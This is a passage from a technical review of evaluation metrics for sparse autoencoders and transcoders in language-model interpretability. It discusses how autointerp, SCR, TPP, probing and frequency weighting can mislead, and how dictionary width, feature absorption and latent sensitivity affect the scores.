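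The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to find. Two measures then compare the SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent j with a different feature i so that the directions match as well as possible overall, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

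$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, L the number of latents and N the number of features. If two latents match their features with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, MCC is 0.8. The other measure, F1, treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it and checks whether the two are active at the same times.

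Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and created artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Chanin added a perfect dictionary, whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with MCC across the trained SAEs.

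| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations of features | k = 1 | 0.55 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations of features | k = 16 | 0.82 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks the ground truth fairly well, but its scores can saturate. On single-feature tasks with k = 16, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy on these tasks does little to distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

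TPP at its usual setting has no relation to MCC. It correlated better with MCC on features outside the range the SAEs should have learned, where a good measure would show no relation. With 10 latents removed, SCR scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it looks acceptable when only the trained SAEs are compared. With 500 removed, worse SAEs tend to score higher on SCR.

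Chanin repeated the test on three variations of the data, for example with features active half as often or 1.5 times as often. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across these variations. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are rough. But together with the decline during training, they support Chanin's advice to stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

Chanin rates sae-probes the most reliable of the six measures, and says this is probably because it uses far more datasets and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation. The evidence that sae-probes is valid is indirect, because the artificial tasks resemble sparse probing in general but include none of its 113 datasets.

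Reconstruction is a very reliable measure, but it can mislead. In Chanin's training runs, it separated SAEs more clearly than any other score and ranked the Matryoshka variants identically from all three starting points. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed artificial data best but recovered its features poorly. When they reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better but recovered the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction.

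This third test could not include autointerp because it needs texts. Autointerp's mean score is known to be fairly repeatable, but there is no comparable evidence that SAEs with higher means have found more of the true features.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a 16,000-latent SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but pointed in another latent's direction. The SAE could no longer reconstruct its input, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but autointerp stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing barely moved. Autointerp and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, so they don't measure whether a latent's direction is related to what makes it fire. SCR and TPP did detect the damage, despite their other faults.

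### A gap of 0.01 between two SAEs

Suppose SAE A scores 0.845 on SAEBench's autointerp measure and SAE B scores 0.835, each in one run with 1,000 random latents. The gap of 0.010 is below Chanin's threshold of 0.016, so it is not enough to conclude that A would score higher if both were scored again.

More runs lower the threshold. If each SAE has S independent runs, the smallest reliable difference between the two averages is

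$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

With s = 0.004, the averages must differ by at least 2.27s, or about 0.009, with three runs of each SAE, and by 1.46s, or about 0.006, with five. Chanin states lower multiples, 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula. If the averages stay at 0.845 and 0.835, a difference of 0.010, three runs of each SAE are just enough.

Reusing the same 1,000 latents in every run halved the standard deviation to 0.002 in Chanin's tests, which would put the threshold for single runs at 0.008. But the smaller standard deviation leaves out the error from choosing those latents. A gap above that threshold would be reliable only for the latents in the sample, and another 1,000 might reverse it.

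Even a gap that persists across fresh samples applies only to the two dictionaries tested. To say that A's method is better, the researcher has to train several SAEs with each method and treat each trained SAE as one observation. Running the evaluation five times on one SAE from each method is not a substitute, because all five scores for an SAE depend on the same training run, which may have turned out unusually well or badly.

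The gap also has to persist when the metric or pipeline changes. In the Pythia experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.021 above the BatchTopK SAE on detection and 0.080 below it on simulation. With about 250 latents per SAE, both gaps are slightly more than two standard errors, so a paper that reported only one metric could have presented that metric's winner as statistically significant.

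## Which latents are sampled and which architectures that favours

A plain mean gives every sampled latent the same weight, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million. It also leaves out latents that rarely or never fire, and the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Methods differ in all of these respects, so one method can have a higher mean because of what the mean counts, even if its units are no better.

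### What a plain average leaves out

Every autointerp pipeline needs some minimum of activity before it can test a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) ran each latent over 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens and skipped it if its activation varied in fewer than 20 of them. In MLP layers, this rule could remove more than half of a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows the SAEBench protocol, discards latents that have no activity left once the evaluator masks their strongest positions.

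The share of latents that such rules remove depends on the dictionary and the text. Over 10 million tokens of web text, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in a 16,000-latent SAE for the same model. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, the larger SAE's share was 15%. A rule that required more than 200 activations on the web text would therefore favour the larger dictionary if its rarest latents were also its lowest-scoring.

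Very frequent latents cause the opposite problem, because they stay in the sample but count only once. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents. Ninety-nine of them score 0.90 and fire on 0.1% of tokens each, and one scores 0.55 and fires on 40%. With $s_i$ as the score of latent i and $p_i$ as the share of tokens on which it fires, the plain and frequency-weighted means are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i = \frac{99 \times 0.90 + 0.55}{100} \approx 0.90$$

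$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{0.099 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.55}{0.499} \approx 0.62$$

The plain mean is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The weighted mean is the expected score of the latent behind an activation picked at random from real text. Four in five activations belong to the one latent that is nearly impossible to explain. Replacing it with a latent that scores 0.90 would raise the weighted mean by 0.28 but the plain mean by only 0.0035, well below the 0.016 gap that Chanin considers reliable between two SAEBench runs.

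Neither mean covers the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia 70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. Neurons leave nothing out, so when the two are compared by mean score, the neurons' average covers the whole activation while the SAE's covers only the part it captured.

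Researchers often report the share of variance that an SAE explains, but this figure can hide a large loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activation values are enormous. These values can put nearly all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

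$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

If PC1 holds 99% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), an SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance has a total error of only 0.3%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

### Weighting latents by frequency

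Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend reporting the frequency-weighted mean alongside the plain mean. They imagine an SAE with M latents for an N-dimensional activation. N of the latents reconstruct the activation in full, with no attempt to be interpretable, and each of the others detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens. If M is much larger than N, the plain mean is excellent, although the pair detectors contribute nothing to the reconstruction. For example, with 131,072 latents and 3,584 dimensions, the plain mean would be 0.99 if the pair detectors scored 1 and the other latents 0.5. The weighted mean would be close to 0.5, because each pair detector rarely fires.

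A comparison at equal L0 would expose this extreme case, since thousands of latents would be active on every token. But it can miss milder cases, because L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies and doesn't depend on how they are distributed. One latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 400 latents that each fire on 0.1%. Penalising L0 in training, as in a standard JumpReLU SAE, therefore doesn't specifically discourage very frequent latents, and neither does TopK. Smith and colleagues found such latents in both designs and often could not interpret them.

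They tried to remove them by adding a term that grows with the square of the frequency. The penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. With $p_0$ at 0.1, the latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs 2.0λ, while the 400 rare ones together cost 0.404λ.

Smith and colleagues trained 131,000-latent SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, comparing the variant with the new penalty to standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. Plain averages showed no clear pattern, with TopK and Gated SAEs slightly ahead. Weighted averages showed more clearly that nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 rose, though the variant with the new penalty began to score higher again at large L0. This variant also tended to beat standard JumpReLU, and Gated SAEs did best at low L0. So weighting lowers scores most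 for designs whose frequent latents are hard to explain, and the small lead that TopK and Gated SAEs have under plain averaging does not hold at high L0 when scores are weighted.

At every level of sparsity, more frequent latents tended to score lower. A similar pattern appears outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a failed first attempt to test whether latents that recur across training runs are more interpretable than those that don't. The researchers had matched the two groups on frequency, which put both in a band of frequent latents where almost nothing was clearly interpretable, so there was no difference to find. They then sampled from a less frequent band.

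However, frequent latents do not always score worst. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the innermost latents of a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the activation on their own, had a mean correlation score of 0.74, against 0.57 for the outermost. On fuzzing, the first latents also scored above average, but scores dropped quickly after them. The outer groups usually hold most of the latents, so an unweighted mean mostly reflects their scores. If the inner latents also fire more often, which is likely because they carry general concepts, weighting by firing frequency would raise the average score of Matryoshka SAEs.

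Random sampling also gives latents that copy a single neuron less weight than their share of the activity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined an SAE with 262,144 latents on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B. In that SAE, 4.39% of the latents closely matched one neuron, but they produced 19.2% of the activity. A random sample of 1,000 latents would include about 44 of them.

Weighted means are noisier than plain means, because a few latents carry most of the weight. If each latent's score has a random error of 0.10, the plain mean of the 100 latents above has an error of 0.01 and the weighted mean has an error of 0.08. Testing the most frequent latents on many more texts would reduce the weighted mean's error. The weights also depend on the text. Smith and colleagues used weighted scores for SAEs fine-tuned on chat, where latents common in chat counted for more.

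It is also unclear whether a frequent latent with a low score is a fault. Smith and colleagues say that such latents may stand for meaningful directions that nobody has learned to interpret, and that their penalty may only break each one into several rarer latents that are just as obscure. If the latent that fires on 40% of tokens became 40 latents firing on 1% each, all scoring 0.55, the plain mean would fall from 0.90 to 0.80. The weighted mean would stay at 0.62, so the split would at least not count as progress by that measure.

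### Transcoders against SAEs

Comparisons across kinds of method add another difficulty, because the units may respond to different vectors. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the MLP layers of four models. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear map from input to output:

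$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

In each comparison, the SAE and the skip transcoder had the same number of latents and the same k, used the TopK rule, and were trained on 8 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the explanations for 500 latents, using 50 texts that activated each latent and 50 that did not. The table gives the SAE's result, then the skip transcoder's. The last column is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's output.

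| Model | Latents | k | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 71.8 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

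The choice of latents can't explain these gaps. If scores vary between latents about as much as in the earlier fuzzing results for Gemma 2 9B, the difference between two means of 500 latents has a standard error of roughly 0.9 percentage points, while the smallest gap is 3.8 points. Skip transcoders also scored higher in every row under simulation, which used only 50 latents per method. But each row compares only one trained SAE with one trained skip transcoder, and the fuzzing gap shrinks from 12–15 points on the smallest model to 4 points on the largest.

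Nobody scored the skip transcoder's linear map, which acts on every token and might handle hard-to-explain computation that the latents would otherwise do. The map is not the main source of the gap on Pythia 160M, where plain transcoders, which have no such map, scored 85.4% on fuzzing at k = 32, almost as high as skip transcoders. But these plain transcoders reconstructed less well than the SAEs, with loss increases of 1.23% and 1.46% at the two values of k. The published results for the other three models cover only skip transcoders.

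A larger concern is that the SAEs read the MLP's output, while the transcoders read its input. Autointerp depends only on when a latent fires, so it compares latents that respond to different vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues trained the SAE in their blind rating on MLP inputs for this reason, and found its latents about as interpretable as the transcoder's. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE latents, but only six of the transcoder latents, seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Such latents are easy to explain, so a high score for them is weak evidence of how well a method captures more complex features.

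Location affects scores even when the method stays the same. In their earlier work on SAEs, Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher scores on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, than on MLP outputs. The transcoder results therefore support the practical claim that someone choosing between these particular dictionaries will find the transcoder's latents easier to describe. They do not establish that predicting a layer's output produces better units than reconstructing a vector, because the input and the training target changed together. Training an SAE on the MLP's input, with the same width, k and scoring pipeline, would separate their effects.

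Some other results suggest a real difference. Explanations of transcoder latents stayed accurate at lower activations and produced fewer false positives. However, Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders and SAEs performed about equally on sparse probing, apart from a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. Absorption results were also similar, but noisy.

### Neurons and principal components in an on/off test

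Detection and fuzzing suit units that are clearly on or off, but a neuron's meaning may lie in how active it is.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) shows how large the gap in scores can be. The paper's five-layer models were trained on short children's stories. In the main model, built for interpretability research, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on a token pass on their values. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from the top activating texts, then classified ten texts on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was silent. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. The 95% intervals for the sparse and dense models are far apart, so sparsity rather than width explains most of the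 difference.

That leaves two explanations. Sparse neurons may have clearer meanings, or they may simply be easier to score in an on/off test.

A hypothetical example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a unit measures how positive a text is, and positivity is normally distributed across texts. A judge given the correct explanation estimates positivity with random errors as large as the variation between texts. If the unit is active on every text above the average, the judge's balanced accuracy is 0.75, because many texts are close to the dividing line. If the unit is active only on the most positive 0.1% of texts, and the inactive texts are chosen at random, balanced accuracy can reach about 0.92, even though the quantity, the explanation and the judge are the same. Korznikov and colleagues sampled active texts in proportion to their activation strength, which would raise the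 0.75 to about 0.80.

The test format could therefore account for some of their gap, but they also have evidence that doesn't depend on the format. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One combined body parts, verbs after "they", time expressions and the words "again" and "in". These dense neurons were mixtures, so a fair test should score them lower.

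Graded tests can err in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to compare SAE latents in Pythia 70M with four alternatives: the residual stream's coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, while ICA finds directions along which their values are furthest from a bell curve. With 150 units per method, SAE latents scored highest in the early layers, matched ICA by layer 4, and had almost no advantage in the last layer.

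When they scored the units on random fragments only, all scores fell, but SAEs still did best, especially in early layers. They point out that this version probably underrates SAEs, because sparse latents may hardly fire in a small random sample.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether sparsity explained the SAEs' lead. A principal component is active on half of all possible inputs, whereas an SAE latent is active only above a threshold. They therefore allowed only the K strongest PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, with K equal to the SAE's average number of active latents. This removed only a small fraction of the SAEs' lead. Units with skewed, heavy-tailed activations did tend to score higher, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

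The control is informative but not decisive, because keeping only the K strongest values can damage a method that spreads information over many weak ones. The cut-off that Paulo and colleagues used for neurons has the same limitation.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that every new dictionary method should be compared with MLP neurons, a baseline missing from recent work on tracing circuits. It also suggests that changes in model design, such as gated MLPs, may have made neuron activity sparser. If so, neurons' disadvantage in an on/off test would vary between models, and results from GPT-2 might not hold for newer models.

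### Removing one dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's experiment shows how the choice of latents can determine whether a change appears to matter. Because PC1 is large in many models, an SAE has to reconstruct it, but the TopK rule allows many ways to do so. A single latent can point along PC1, or several latents can point partly along it while their other components cancel. SAEs trained from different starting points use different sets of latents to reconstruct it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run.

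Their remedy, called bypass, removes PC1 before the SAE sees the activation and adds it back to the reconstruction:

$$x' = x - (v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1$$

where x is the activation minus its average and $v_1$ is the PC1 direction. They then scored two groups of latents from each SAE, the 100 whose removal most increased the model's prediction loss and 100 chosen at random. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small judged them, then the two swapped roles. The table shows the detection AUC for the standard SAE and then for the SAE with bypass.

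| Model | Top 100, Qwen explains | Top 100, Mistral explains | Random 100, Qwen explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 | 0.753 → 0.757 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 | 0.773 → 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 | 0.789 → 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 | 0.819 → 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 | 0.832 → 0.806 |
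| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 → 0.768 | 0.728 → 0.757 | 0.833 → 0.801 |

A benchmark that sampled latents at random would show almost no effect, since the random group changed by at most 0.032 on any model. The latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1% of those that fire, so a random sample of 100 contains about one. But they are common among the most important latents, which a researcher tracing the model's behaviour would look at first.

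The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. On GPT-2 it was 0.257 with one pairing and 0.049 with the other. When Mistral wrote the explanations and the silent texts came from latents with similar directions, the improvement disappeared on GPT-2 and Qwen. Each result comes from a single SAE per condition.

The mean score on Llama may have dropped because bypass removed the latents that reconstruct PC1, which were easy to score. Delisle and Tan found that Llama's extreme values occur mainly at the start of a text, and that these latents fire almost only there. Each of their test items consists of a token and up to 32 tokens before it, so an item for such a latent would contain little besides the token itself, and a judge could recognise it by its length. The remaining latents could be as good as before. Scoring the Llama latents again without first-position items would test this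 explanation.

The problem also affects some architectures more than others. In models with a dominant PC1, the important latents of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recurred less often than average. In ReLU SAEs, which penalise the total size of the activations, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents recurred. Delisle and Tan did not compare autointerp scores across these architectures, so it is not known whether ReLU SAEs would also score higher on their most important latents.

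### Telling a biased metric from a better method

A metric is biased towards a decomposition method if it rates that method higher than another that captures the model's features equally well. Another autointerp score can't rule this out if it has the same bias. The clearest evidence comes from a model whose features are already known.

Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse model in this way. Each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron, so an ideal decomposition would recover those vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8, and measured

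$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

which is the average similarity between each true vector $u_i$ and the closest learned vector $r_j$. The transcoder reached 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also won when they changed k to 4 or 16 and when they used BatchTopK or Matryoshka versions, with three training runs each. No language model judged anything in this test, so the result can't come from a bias in autointerp.

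The test has its own bias towards transcoders, because the sparse model's neurons fire according to a linear function of the MLP's input, just as a transcoder's latents do. The SAE has to infer the active neurons from their sum, a vector with only 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder still does better when its sparsity rule differs from the model's, but every version they tested uses a linear function of the same input. A production model with dense MLPs also has no such set of sparse neurons to recover. The result makes it more likely that the transcoders' lead in autointerp reflects a real advantage, but it doesn't show how much of the lead that advantage explains.

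For neurons and principal components, the most useful evidence would come from changing the test while keeping the units fixed. If the judge instead predicts activation strength on a broad sample of text and SAE latents still lead by a similar margin, the on/off format is not responsible for their lead, whereas a sharply smaller margin would mean that much of the lead came from the format. Comparing units within bands of equal firing frequency would also help, since a difference that disappears within every band comes from how often the units fire. That comparison requires pipelines to publish each latent's frequency next to its score, which would also let readers calculate the weighted mean themselves.

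## How dictionary size changes the scores

A latent's firing frequency depends partly on the size of its dictionary. In a dictionary of M latents, the average latent fires on a share

$$\bar p = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

of all tokens. With an L0 of 50, that share is 0.31% for 16,384 latents, 0.038% for 131,072 and 0.005% for about a million. A comparison between a small and a large dictionary is therefore also a comparison between common latents and rare ones.

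### Which scores rise and which fall

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, averaging over those with an L0 between 40 and 200. As width increased, autointerp scores and loss recovered generally rose for every architecture. Absorption got worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs, and sparse probing scores hardly changed. Reporting only autointerp would therefore make larger dictionaries look better, even though their absorption is worse.

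The pattern was similar in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, where SAE widths run from 16,000 to about a million. Wider SAEs scored better on autointerp and loss recovered but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the losses. If a large dictionary spreads gender over many latents, removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. Matryoshka SAEs may avoid this because of their nested design.

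SCR may fall with width simply because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the 16,000- and 65,000-latent SAEs with 5 to 500 latents removed. They report that SCR still fell with width for the non-hierarchical designs, although it rose for ReLU SAEs, which had the lowest scores, and for Matryoshka SAEs. But they removed the same number of latents at both widths. Removing similar fractions, such as 5 latents from the smaller SAE and 20 from the larger one, would test this explanation more directly. SCR also ranked a perfect dictionary below some trained SAEs in Chanin's tests, so absorption is stronger evidence that width does harm.

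The SAEs in the width comparison all trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the largest used about 16 times as much compute as the smallest. Each of its latents also had fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times during training in the smallest dictionary and 0.6 million times in the largest. The scores could change if every dictionary had the same compute, or if the large ones trained for longer.

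The stated width can also overstate how many latents a dictionary uses. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) trained SAEs on models of heart signals with 96 latents active at a time. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionaries to 34% in those 16 times larger and 60% in those 32 times larger, so the last doubling added only about 20% more working latents. The largest dictionaries also explained less of the variance than the smallest, 94.8% compared with 96.8%. The same check for dead latents applies to language models, because two dictionaries of equal stated width may differ greatly in working latents.

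On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that the median score was only 0.03 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection with a dictionary of 131,000 latents than with one of 16,000. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that removing the cues in the marks barely changed the fuzzing gap.

### Narrow latents and base rates

Feature splitting may also explain why autointerp scores rise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a Gemma Scope SAE in which one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens with an uppercase "L". They look for such splits by training a classifier for each letter on its best latent, then on its best two, and so on. They count a split if an extra latent raises the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. They do not consider this kind of split a problem, because both latents are easy to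 identify.

A narrow latent is often easier to describe than a broad one. The texts that activate it are also easier to distinguish from random texts, since fewer random texts resemble them. The test set does not reflect that narrower latents activate less often.

Evaluators add activating texts to test sets for a good reason. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample would probably contain neither, so an explanation that mentioned only Socrates would appear perfect. Karvonen and colleagues use four activating texts and ten random ones for every latent, however rare it is.

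Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the activating texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925 for any latent. In natural text, however, the share of accepted items that really activate the latent is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of items on which the latent is active.

| Latent is active on | Balanced accuracy | Precision in natural text | False alarms per correct acceptance |
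|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item in 100 | 0.925 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 item in 1,000 | 0.925 | 1.8% | 55.5 |
| 1 item in 10,000 | 0.925 | 0.2% | 555.5 |

Someone who used the explanation to search a large body of text for the rarest latent would find almost nothing but false alarms.

The false-alarm rate should fall as latents become narrower, because a more specific explanation fits fewer random texts. This can raise the score even if the explanation is no more precise on ordinary text. Growing a dictionary from 16,384 to 131,072 latents at the same L0 makes the average latent active one-eighth as often. If a latent that was active on 1 item in 100 became eight times rarer, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% to keep precision at 15%. Balanced accuracy would then rise from 0.925 to 0.947.

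On a test set with four activating and ten silent texts, the same change would raise plain accuracy from 0.936 to 0.967. That gain of 0.031 is almost twice the difference that Chanin considers reliable between two SAEBench runs. A gap of about 0.03 between two widths is therefore weak evidence of better explanations, though this example does not prove that the measured gains arise this way.

### Absorption and the missing "short"

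Absorption makes a latent less reliable without necessarily lowering its score. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as "short" always starts with S. The SAE learned one latent that fired on feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent, and another whose direction combined the two features.

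The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose both features are present with strength 1, so the input is $d_0 + d_1$. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along $(d_0 + d_1)/\sqrt{2}$ would reproduce the input with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favours the merged latent. A penalty on L0 has the same effect, because one latent is active instead of two.

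A real example comes from a 16,000-latent SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on other variants of the word. Latent 1085's direction is about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information.

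Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model relies on this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

An autointerp test can easily miss the problem. The explainer is given texts on which latent 6510 fires and writes something like "words that start with S". This explanation fits all the test texts on which the latent fires. It fails on "short", but the test detects that only if the word appears in one of the other test texts, which come from random text. SAEBench's test windows are 21 tokens long, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, so ten of them contain 210 tokens. If absorbed words make up one token in 5,000, there is only about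 a 4% chance that any appears. Latent 1085 has a simple explanation and probably scores well, so absorption could even raise the dictionary's average score.

Wider dictionaries can hold more word-specific latents, which can absorb general ones. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, and more at low L0. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

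Zhang and Wang describe a related problem they call feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In a 65,000-latent SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding each latent's direction to the model's activations had very similar effects on its output (cosine similarity 0.94). Both latents could have accurate explanations of when they fire, and a mean score would then count two successes even though the latents do much the same thing.

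### Whether latents fire when they should

Detecting when a latent fails to fire requires new texts on which it should fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, obtained such texts without using written explanations. They prompted GPT-4.1 mini with 15 snippets that activate a latent and asked for ten new ones with the same properties. For a latent that fires on "watermelon", one new text described a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party. Sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate the latent.

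In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at about a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAEBench architectures when L0 was close to 80. These included Matryoshka SAEs, so their nested design does not prevent every problem caused by greater width.

The decline remained after Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies. Rare firing alone therefore does not explain the decline.

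High autointerp scores do not guarantee high sensitivity. In one SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had autointerp scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts used to measure sensitivity, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Across all the tested latents in that SAE, the correlation between autointerp score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

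A latent might fail the test because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. The raters called 79% of the texts that didn't activate the latent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated.

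This check rules out most badly written texts, but it does not prove that the latent is at fault. A latent in a large dictionary may track a distinction that people don't notice in 15 examples, so new texts could easily fail to match it. About 30% of the texts were also too short, with five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the latent, and these failed more often. This could explain the trend with width only if short texts were more common for large dictionaries.

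The result also applies only to selected latents. Tian and colleagues kept latents that had at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, and only if at least 90% of the shortened texts still activated them. In Gemma Scope, the second requirement removed 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The remaining latents need little context, so they are probably the easiest to activate with a short new text. If so, the true decline is steeper than the reported one. The trend was the same with other cut-offs.

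### Comparing at equal L0

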